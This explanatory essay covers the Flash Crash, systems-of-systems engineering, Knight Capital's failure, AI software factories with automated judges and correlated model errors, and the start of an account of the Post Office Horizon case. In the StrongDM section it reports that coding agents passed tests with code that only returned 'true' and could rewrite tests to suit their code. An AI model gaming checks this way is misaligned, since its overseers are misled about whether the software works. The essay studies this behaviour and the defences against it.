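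Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually fast, and many of the systems did. Falling prices also set off investors' stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a given price. Some of these orders were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers at absurd prices from firms that did not want to trade. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent. A few other shares sold for about $100,000.

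By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level. They chose that threshold after the event, so an investor who had sold at 55 percent below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

### What caused it

The staff report emphasises the large sale in a market short of buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, looked more closely at the high-frequency traders. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Using the first three days, they identified accounts that traded constantly but held only small positions, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then tested whether these accounts traded differently on the day of the crash.

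The 16 accounts' buying and selling followed price movements in the same way as before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The enormous volume of trading did not mean that the market could absorb a large sale.

This does not entirely clear the high-frequency traders. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

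The paper and the staff report agree, but they are not independent, because the regulators' staff drew on the paper's first draft and all four of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) provide better support in *The Flash Crash*. They examined every order to the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade, and found the staff's account consistent with the data.

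The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offered a different explanation in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. They think the links between markets broke first. Normally, as Menkveld (2017) explained, arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers. Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, describes how prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash. The shares that showed this first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs could easily have profited from such a gap, so its persistence suggests that few were still trading.

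On this account, the fund company was also a victim. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that poor prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the sale. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, so more than half came too late to have caused the fall in the E-mini. But the first 35,000 were almost nine times as many as the high-frequency traders ever held. The two researchers call their evidence suggestive and do not know why the links broke.

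In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. Aldrich and colleagues considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They also found unexplained anomalies, near the start and end of the crash, in the data feeds that firms use to follow prices. Bad data may have given firms a good reason to stop trading, or the frantic trading may have disrupted the feeds.

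These explanations are partly compatible, because a large sale does more damage when there are few buyers and the links between markets are weak. How much each factor mattered is still disputed, and nobody can test this by repeating the afternoon without the fund company's sale.

### A system of systems

Engineers call a market like this one a *system of systems*. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) defines the term by two properties. The parts can do useful work on their own (operational independence), and their owners run them at least partly for their own purposes (managerial independence). A trading program qualifies as such a part because its owner could use it profitably on another exchange. A missile is not a system of systems, however complicated it is, because no one runs its motor and sensor as separate systems.

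SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, lists three further characteristics that Maier thought typical. The parts are geographically spread out, the whole keeps evolving, and interactions between the parts produce *emergent behaviour* that no part produces alone. A price collapse that no firm intended is an example.

Engineers also distinguish four types of systems of systems by how much control anyone has over the whole. Maier's scheme had three, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added the acknowledged type to describe many American defence systems:

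- A *directed* system has a central manager, and its parts normally serve the whole. An air defence network under a single command is an example.
- An *acknowledged* system has a manager, goals and a budget, but the parts keep their own owners and money, so changes depend on agreement.
- A *collaborative* system has members who voluntarily pursue an agreed purpose. The internet's engineers develop its standards this way, with no central body that can force anyone to adopt them.
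- A *virtual* system has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose.

The trading programs of 2010 came closest to the virtual type, although the exchanges they used had rules and managers. An inspector checking the programs one by one could have approved most of them. The fund company's program tied its sales to volume, as instructed. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings small. Other firms' systems stopped trading when prices looked suspicious, a sensible precaution against bad data, and the exchanges matched orders at the posted prices. But the market needed someone to keep buying as prices fell, and in the E-mini market no firm had a duty to do so. This requirement was not in any part's specification, so checking each part against its own specification could not have revealed it.

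Engineers often can't test a whole system of systems in advance, although that would have been the obvious remedy here. According to SEBoK, nobody may have the authority or the money to do it, the owners update their parts at different times, and repeating a full test after every update costs too much. The best available evidence often comes from simulations or from the system in operation.

### Counting the interactions

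An inspector who tests n programs one at a time needs n tests. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each program can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. There are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, because each program is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ groups, and the n single programs and the empty group do not count.

| Programs | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
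|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 16 | 120 | 65,519 |
| 15,000 | About 112 million | A number with more than 4,500 digits |

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts among the roughly 15,000 in their data. If one of the 16 firms updates its program, the inspector has to retest that program alone and in all 32,767 groups of two or more that include it, 15 of which are pairs. Programs also behave differently in different conditions. If each of the 16 can be trading normally, trading cautiously or stopped, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations.

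Most of these combinations would be harmless, and engineers usually avoid having to test them by limiting how parts can affect one another. That is difficult in a market because every program reads and influences the same prices.

### Engineering without an owner

*Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2012) uses the Flash Crash to argue that ordinary software engineering cannot handle such systems. It calls the market a *coalition of systems*, whose members cooperate, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits them. Members may be hostile to one another, and may leave or change without notice.

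Sommerville and colleagues identified three assumptions behind the usual way of building a system part by part: an owner controls the system's development, people make decisions rationally and on technical grounds, and the problem and the system's boundaries are clear. In a coalition of systems, nobody can order a rival to change its program, office politics shape decisions, and the boundary moves as members join and leave.

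Sommerville and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of complexity. *Epistemic complexity* comes from not knowing enough about a system with too many parts, and better tools can reduce it. *Inherent complexity* comes from relationships that keep changing while the system is in use, so engineers cannot analyse them all beforehand. They concluded that regulators almost certainly cannot certify coalitions by current methods, and proposed estimating the probability that a coalition keeps essential properties such as safety. This probability would be hard to estimate for rare market crashes, as it is for deaths in driverless cars, because there are so few events to count.

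The Flash Crash supports their argument better than their other example, the British programme to automate health records. The government abandoned that programme after ten years, at an estimated cost of $5 billion to $10 billion. It had one main customer, so its failure illustrates politics and shifting requirements more than the lack of an owner. They also wrote that there had been no warning signs before the Flash Crash. Menkveld and Yueshen later found a possible signal in the widening price gaps between markets, which Yueshen thinks might give three to ten minutes' warning. People may therefore be able to monitor a coalition of systems even if they can't certify it.

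### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine *interactive complexity*, in which parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see at the time, with *tight coupling*, in which one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

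Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each device adds interactions of its own. He also thought that no organisation could fully provide both the freedom for people on the spot to improvise, which complexity requires, and the rehearsed responses under central control that tight coupling requires.

In 2009, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and three colleagues replied that Perrow had considered only redundancy, or backup parts, as a way to make systems safer. Engineers can also remove interactions or build in delays. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Even if no part breaks, accidents happen when nobody enforces the necessary limits on the behaviour of the whole system. Whoever or whatever enforces a limit needs a goal, a way to observe the system, a model of how it behaves and the power to act.

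The Chicago exchange's five-second pause fits Leveson's description. Its goal was to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders. The exchange's system had access to the waiting orders and could calculate whether executing them would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could submit or cancel orders but no trades took place, which gave buyers time to return. This is only one case, and the price might have recovered anyway, but it suggests that a well-placed limit can work even if nobody understands all the programs it applies to.

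### Limits on the whole market

In 2010 the regulators and exchanges began adding such limits for shares. They first paused trading in single shares whose prices moved too far too fast, and banned stub quotes. From 2013 they replaced those pauses with *price bands*. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share averages $40, nobody can sell it for less than $38, and if trading stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A share can still fall a long way in steps, but it can't go from $40 to one cent in a few minutes.

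They also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market. The old rule applied only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10 percent, and on 6 May it fell about 9. Under the new rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. The S&P 500 was down 8.6 percent at its lowest point on 6 May, so the new rule would have stopped trading.

In *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan found that the spread of trading across many venues helped explain the extreme prices. He expected the reforms to help but warned that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall at the opening, the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. The pauses made it hard for arbitrageurs to value the funds that held the paused securities, and some funds traded far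 below the value of their holdings. The price bands were a safety device that had created a new interaction, as Perrow would have expected.

The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended. These limits give investors a reason to trust the market without understanding every trading program, because they limit the damage if the programs interact badly, and a named exchange has to apply them.

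### A chief executive's signature

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to individual brokers. The SEC had proposed it in January, before the crash, because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them. The rule requires a broker to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks and cannot leave them to the customer. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

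The rule would probably not have stopped the fund company's sale, which was deliberate, affordable and split into small orders. The rule protects the market from one broker's failure, whereas price bands and trading halts also limit the harm when every broker's controls are working.

A faulty software update at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, tested the rule on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a marker on orders that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete,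 and had not retested Power Peg afterward, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Its staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, which then ran Power Peg too. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

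The rule had applied to Knight for a year. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have taken effect almost at once. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

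Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that year, but it stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and charged no individual. The rule called for the right control, but the signature did not ensure that the control existed. Sending a runaway order through a test version of the system first, to see whether the limit stopped it, would have provided better evidence.

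Accountability was still clearer than after the Flash Crash. Knight caused the problem and bore nearly all the loss, and a competitor took over the firm within a year. The SEC could also penalise Knight for poor controls without showing that anyone had intended harm.

### AI agents and single networks

Companies now build services from AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. A travel company's agent might run on one supplier's model, use another's search tool and negotiate with an airline's booking agent. Each supplier can change its product without asking the others, so the service is a system of systems in Maier's sense. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a minor error in one agent's output can spread as other agents act on it. The paper recommends evaluating the communication between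 agents as well as each agent alone. It also calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter, records of which version was in use, and clear boundaries of responsibility.

Many teams of agents have a single owner. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in such teams. For example, some agents ignored what others told them or withheld information that others needed. Interactions can therefore go wrong even under one designer, but that designer can change any agent and retest the whole team. When the agents belong to different companies, those companies have to agree by contract who keeps the logs, who gives notice of changes and who can stop a transaction.

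The market access rule suggests that a company that lets an agent spend money should set a limit that neither the agent nor its supplier can change. Knight's experience shows that the limit must be able to block a payment. This would not prevent every failure. Agents from rival companies may run on the same underlying model, so many could make the same mistake at once, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout, even if each agent stayed within its limit.

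The comparison with a market fails for a single neural network, because one layer does nothing useful by itself and no separate owner runs it for a purpose of its own. After the Flash Crash, investigators could trace trades to accounts and ask the owners what their programs were for. Nobody chose the individual numbers in a neural network, so investigators could question only the company that trained it and the people who decided to use it.

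## Software written and tested by AI agents

When Knight Capital's trading software failed in 2012, investigators could read the code and trace the loss to one server that a technician had missed. In July 2025, three engineers at StrongDM, an American company whose products control access to firms' databases and other systems, set out to build software whose code no person writes or reads. They announced their "Software Factory" in February 2026.

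In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, writes that humans on his team must not write or review code. People start by describing the software they want. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program is enough. AI agents then write code, run it, and revise it based on the results.

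With earlier models, small mistakes piled up during long tasks until the program collapsed. McCarthy says this changed in October 2024, when a new version of Anthropic's Claude began to make programs better the longer it worked on them.

### How "return true" passed the tests

The engineers first checked the agents' work with ordinary tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the correct one. Suppose a function must decide whether an employee may open a payroll database, and the test checks that the payroll manager may. The function should look up the manager's permissions, but one containing only the instruction "return true" would also pass, even though it would give everyone access. StrongDM's agents took this kind of shortcut. McCarthy adds that an agent can rewrite a test to suit the code if the team stores the two together.

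In the payroll example, the code passes the test, but the test is at fault because it never checks whether the function refuses anyone.

The team therefore turned to *scenarios*, each describing what a user wants to get done from start to finish. They often hid the scenarios from the coding agents, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on examples they left out of its training. An AI model judges whether each simulated session would have satisfied the user, and the share of sessions it approves is the program's *satisfaction* score.

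The StrongDM team's software manages permissions across several outside services. Testing against the real services would have been slow and sometimes risky, so the agents built replicas of six of them, including the login service Okta, the messaging service Slack and Google Docs. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). As he understood it, the team gave the agents a service's public documentation and had them imitate the service. They aimed for full compatibility with the libraries that outside programmers use to connect to the real one. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour, with simulated employees asking for access to one system after another.

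A replica may still differ from the original wherever the documentation is wrong or the libraries don't cover the original's behavior. Software that depends on such a difference could get a perfect score and still fail the first day a customer uses it.

Hiding the scenarios also gives less protection than one might expect, because the agents keep revising until the program passes them. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one faulty version in ten, and an agent submits ten faulty versions of the same feature. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

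1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

*The Principles* requires the program to keep passing. This helps if the judge's errors are random, since a lucky pass is unlikely to recur, but not if the judge has a blind spot and makes the same mistake every time.

### Measuring an automated judge

StrongDM's scoring model is an *automated judge*, a program that decides whether another system's output is acceptable. People test a judge by labeling a set of cases as sound or faulty, running the judge on the same cases and comparing the results. They need to measure both the share of sound cases it passes and the share of faulty cases it rejects, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 10 percent of changes to a program are faulty, a judge that passes every change is 90 percent accurate even though it rejects none of the faulty ones.

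Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The judge passes 95 percent of the sound changes and rejects 90 percent of the faulty ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Faulty changes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The judge has cut the share of faulty changes from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent (10 of the 865 it accepted). It has also rejected 45 sound changes, a third of all its rejections.

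The judge's pass rate is 86.5 percent, although 90 percent of the changes are sound. To correct for this, let s be the true share of sound changes, a the share of sound changes that the judge passes, and b the share of faulty changes that it rejects. The observed pass rate p combines the sound changes it passes with the faulty ones it lets through:

p = sa + (1 − s)(1 − b)

Solving for s gives

s = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

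In the example, this is (0.865 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.765/0.85, which is 0.90.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Without it, a judge's pass rate can also make bad work look better than it is. If half of the changes were sound, this judge would pass 52.5 percent of them. At these error rates, the pass rate is too high when fewer than two thirds of the changes are sound, and too low when more are.

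The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the labelled cases used to calculate it. If people had estimated the judge's two rates from 100 sound and 100 faulty cases, the margin of error by Lee and colleagues' method would be about 5 or 6 percentage points. Most of that comes from uncertainty about how often the judge passes sound changes, so labelling more sound cases would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few cases of each type first, then using the results to decide which type to label more of.

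A team worried about releasing faults needs more faulty cases instead. A judge that catches 90 out of 100 faulty cases could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent, which would leave between 6 and 17 faulty changes in the example. The correction also can't identify the faulty changes, so the team may know that about ten of the 865 are faulty without knowing which ones.

The correction is of little use if the judge is barely better than a coin toss. In the example, a + b − 1 is 0.85, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate moves the corrected figure by about 1.2 points. For a judge that passes 55 percent of sound changes and rejects 60 percent of faulty ones, a + b − 1 is only 0.15, and the same error moves the corrected figure by almost 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

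### What a second judge adds

Suppose the team adds a second judge with the same two rates and releases only the changes that both accept. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the second catches nine of the ten faulty changes that the first missed and rejects about 43 more sound ones. But if the judges tend to miss the same faulty changes, the second might catch only five of the ten. Measuring each judge separately would not distinguish these cases.

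In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption, that failures are independent, on programs written by people. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. Based on each version's failure rate, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases if failures were independent, but this happened in 1,255. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

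AI models have even more in common than those students, since companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

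Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, since question writers often include a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. But a fault that both judges miss gets through whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Replacing two mediocre judges with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both judges make.

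Later measurements found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For comparison, 15 independent voters who were each right 75 percent of the time would reach a correct majority on about 98 percent of yes-or-no questions. On 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

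*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, and an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

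Judges can also favour models from their own company. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the overrating was often worse for models from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers where its own were wrong. A judge that inspects code for faults may do better, since it does more than compare answers. Still, a team should not assume that a judge's error rates on one model's code hold for another's. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of judge and model separately.

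These studies cover exam questions, law and forecasts, so they don't show whether one faulty change or five would remain in the example. A company can measure this for its own judges by planting known faults in the code and counting how many both judges miss.

### More code than people can read

The best argument for the factory is that people cannot keep up with the agents. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, cites data from Linear, a maker of project-tracking software, showing that teams using agents submit five times as many changes as two years earlier. The average user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, went from adding 3,500 lines of code in January 2025 to 8,600 about 18 months later. At 200 lines an hour, a common recommendation for careful inspection, reading 8,600 lines would take 43 hours.

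Human reviewers also miss many defects. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004), drawing on earlier studies, reports that informal code reviews typically find 25 percent of defects and formal inspections find 60 percent. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not reliably do better. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of faults would miss 40 of the 100 faulty changes in the example, while the imaginary judge would miss ten.

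These miss rates also make it harder to measure judges accurately. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but if the labelers miss a fault, a judge that also misses it is scored as correct. Planted faults avoid this problem because the team already knows where they are, though they may be easier to find than natural ones.

The factory can also test what reviewers rarely can, such as how the software behaves when Okta stops responding halfway through a request. Code that looks right can still fail when it interacts with another system. McCarthy says some of the failures the team tests would be dangerous or impossible to stage on live services.

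But the savings may be small. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison estimated that at about $20,000 a month and thought the method would be much less interesting at that price.

The score is also limited evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 sessions without a failure would show that fewer than one in 1,000 fail, but only for sessions like those in the scenarios. Running 30 scenarios a hundred times each shows little about a 31st. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and found that organisations establish trust in several ways, including using statistics and limiting what the AI can affect. They propose that the more authority a company gives its agents, the stronger its other safeguards need to be. A satisfaction score might be enough for an internal calendar,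 but one interviewee, who works on driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours.

### Faults that leave the user satisfied

StrongDM's own product shows a weakness in measuring satisfaction. An employee who asks for access to a customer database and gets it will probably be satisfied, even if the software should have refused. Users complain when a fault locks them out, but a fault that lets too many people in may go unnoticed until someone steals the data. The scenarios would have to include intruders and former employees, and the judge would have to count a correct refusal as a success. Willison remarked that security software was the last thing he would have expected a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

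Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that testing is useful because the tester brings different assumptions from the author, and that this difference shrinks when the same kind of AI writes and tests the code. The measurements of shared errors support that concern, but a second model is still useful if it catches even half of the remaining faults.

The essay also asks who is liable if a fault that nobody saw lets an intruder in. The candidates are the engineers who designed the factory, the supplier of the AI model and the company that sold the product. A customer would naturally start with the seller, but software contracts have long limited what sellers owe when their products fail. The essay notes that the same disclaimers now cover code that no one has read. A seller could instead tie a warranty to its scenarios and scores, but according to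 the essay, nobody has done so and insurers have no way to price it.

Telling customers how a company made its software may not help them much. A buyer who learns that a product scored 97 percent on hidden scenarios has no standard for deciding whether that is good. The buyer would also need to know what the scenarios covered, how often the judge was wrong, and what the failures were.

### A company that went back to reading code

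HumanLayer, which makes tools for AI-assisted programming, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Its founder, Dex Horthy, described the result at a conference the following June (Horthy, 2026, *Harness Engineering is not Enough*). He recalled that the agents eventually hit a problem they could not solve, however carefully the engineers instructed them. While the site was down and its users were angry, someone had to dig through code that the team had stopped reading three months earlier. The company has since resumed code review.

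Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. A model attempts a task, gets a reward if the program passes its tests, and becomes more likely to work that way again. Untidy code can pass every test and cause problems only months later, when a change to one part breaks several others. By then it is hard to trace the problems to a particular choice during training. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he adds that an agent often finishes a substantial change in under an hour, while the review still takes hours or days. HumanLayer therefore reviews more of the design before the agents start, including which parts the program will have and how they will connect. Agents still handle small changes without this design review.

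HumanLayer sells tools for this kind of planning, so Horthy has an interest in the conclusion. He acknowledges that he cannot prove his broader claim, that models make code harder to maintain, for lack of good tests. The experiment began with models from the middle of 2025, and newer ones are far better. The tests are improving too. Horthy mentions FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, which sets tasks that take several changes to complete and uses a judge model to check whether the code follows quality rules. He doubts that such judges can solve the problem, because a model that could recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place.

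*Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) also cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data. High use of AI was associated with 58 percent more incidents a month and 31 percent more changes that skipped review. This doesn't show that AI caused the incidents, since busier teams may both use more AI and have more incidents. Faros also reports that incidents per change rose by 243 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly figure if teams were making more changes.

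Amazon is a better-known but disputed example. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the report and Amazon's denial that it had introduced such a rule. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, which suggests some extra checking, though not necessarily by a senior engineer.

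Amazon confirms that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an interruption to one of its cloud services. The Financial Times had linked the interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blames a wrongly configured permission and says that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. If Amazon is right, peer review is a sensible precaution whether or not AI is involved.

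The shopping-site incident that did involve AI also shows that having a person in the process may add little protection. According to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. An approver who consulted the same page would probably have approved the mistake.

### Keeping people who can review

Even if the staff of a software factory no longer read its code, some of them must still be able to. They have to label cases to measure the judge's accuracy, recognise security holes that no simulated user would notice, and find faults when the agents can't. Stanford Law School's essay warns that these skills may fade while everything seems to be going well. Bosch and colleagues treat maintaining them as a separate part of trustworthiness, because a company can have excellent automated checks and still be losing the people who understand those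 checks.

Some evidence supports this worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The exercise was short, and it measured how well people learned new skills, not whether they lost existing ones.

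Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a loss of skill when they studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

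Measuring the judge could help engineers preserve their skill at reviewing code. If they regularly review a random selection of changes, some with planted faults, they stay familiar with the code and produce the labelled cases needed for the measurement. The results would also show whether the engineers are getting worse at finding faults.

### The decisions left to people

At StrongDM, people define what the software should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI coding, says human judgement is moving to the start of the process, where people decide what to build, and to the end, where they weigh the evidence before release. Alenezi (2026) argues in *From Determinism to Delegation* that engineers remain responsible for the outcome even when agents write the code, because an agent cannot take responsibility.

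The specification is the first of these decisions. For example, someone has to say that a former employee must lose access within a minute of leaving, because agents can't infer a company's policy from code that has never implemented it. The scenarios determine whether anyone finds out that the software breaks this rule. Software can also draft scenarios, and McCarthy's post shows a screen for curating synthetic ones, but a person who knows the customers still has to notice which scenarios are missing.

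Someone also has to decide how strict the judge should be. Suppose the team in the example could adjust its judge to reject 95 percent of faulty changes but pass only 85 percent of sound ones. Five faulty changes would get through instead of ten, but the judge would reject 135 sound changes instead of 45. The stricter setting prevents five faults and delays 90 more sound changes, so it is worthwhile if releasing a fault does more than 18 times as much harm as rejecting a sound change. That may well be true for a payroll database but not for a lunch menu. Measuring the judge cannot show how much harm each kind of error does, and customers often bear that harm.

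Human approval of software releases has recently become a product. Delinea, a security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced that it and Delinea would offer a human approval step for software factories. Before agents put a new program into use, a named person must sign the release with a key in that person's possession. Delinea is selling this to customers, so the announcement does not mean that StrongDM's own engineers have gone back to reviewing code.

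Such a signature can prove who approved a release, which is an improvement if otherwise nobody would have approved it. However, a person can sign without reading any of the code or looking at any failed scenarios. Before signing, they should at least see which scenarios the program failed, how the team measured the judge, and what has changed since the last release.

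## The Post Office Horizon convictions

The Post Office held Britain's sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, responsible for errors in its faulty accounting system, Horizon. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to repay it, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, puts the number at about 1,000 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Some 236 people went to prison (City AM, *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*).

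The state-owned Post Office was the supposed victim in most of these cases, and it also investigated and prosecuted them itself, without the police or the public prosecutor. Fujitsu, the Japanese company that supplied and maintained Horizon, provided technical witnesses.

### One branch in Surrey

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should be holding. At the end of each accounting period she counted the money, and it kept coming up short. She suspected her staff of stealing and borrowed from relatives to make up the difference. Horizon had no option for disputing a figure, and a branch had to declare that its accounts balanced before it could start the next period. She signed off accounts she knew were wrong. In January 2008 auditors found a shortfall of £74,609.

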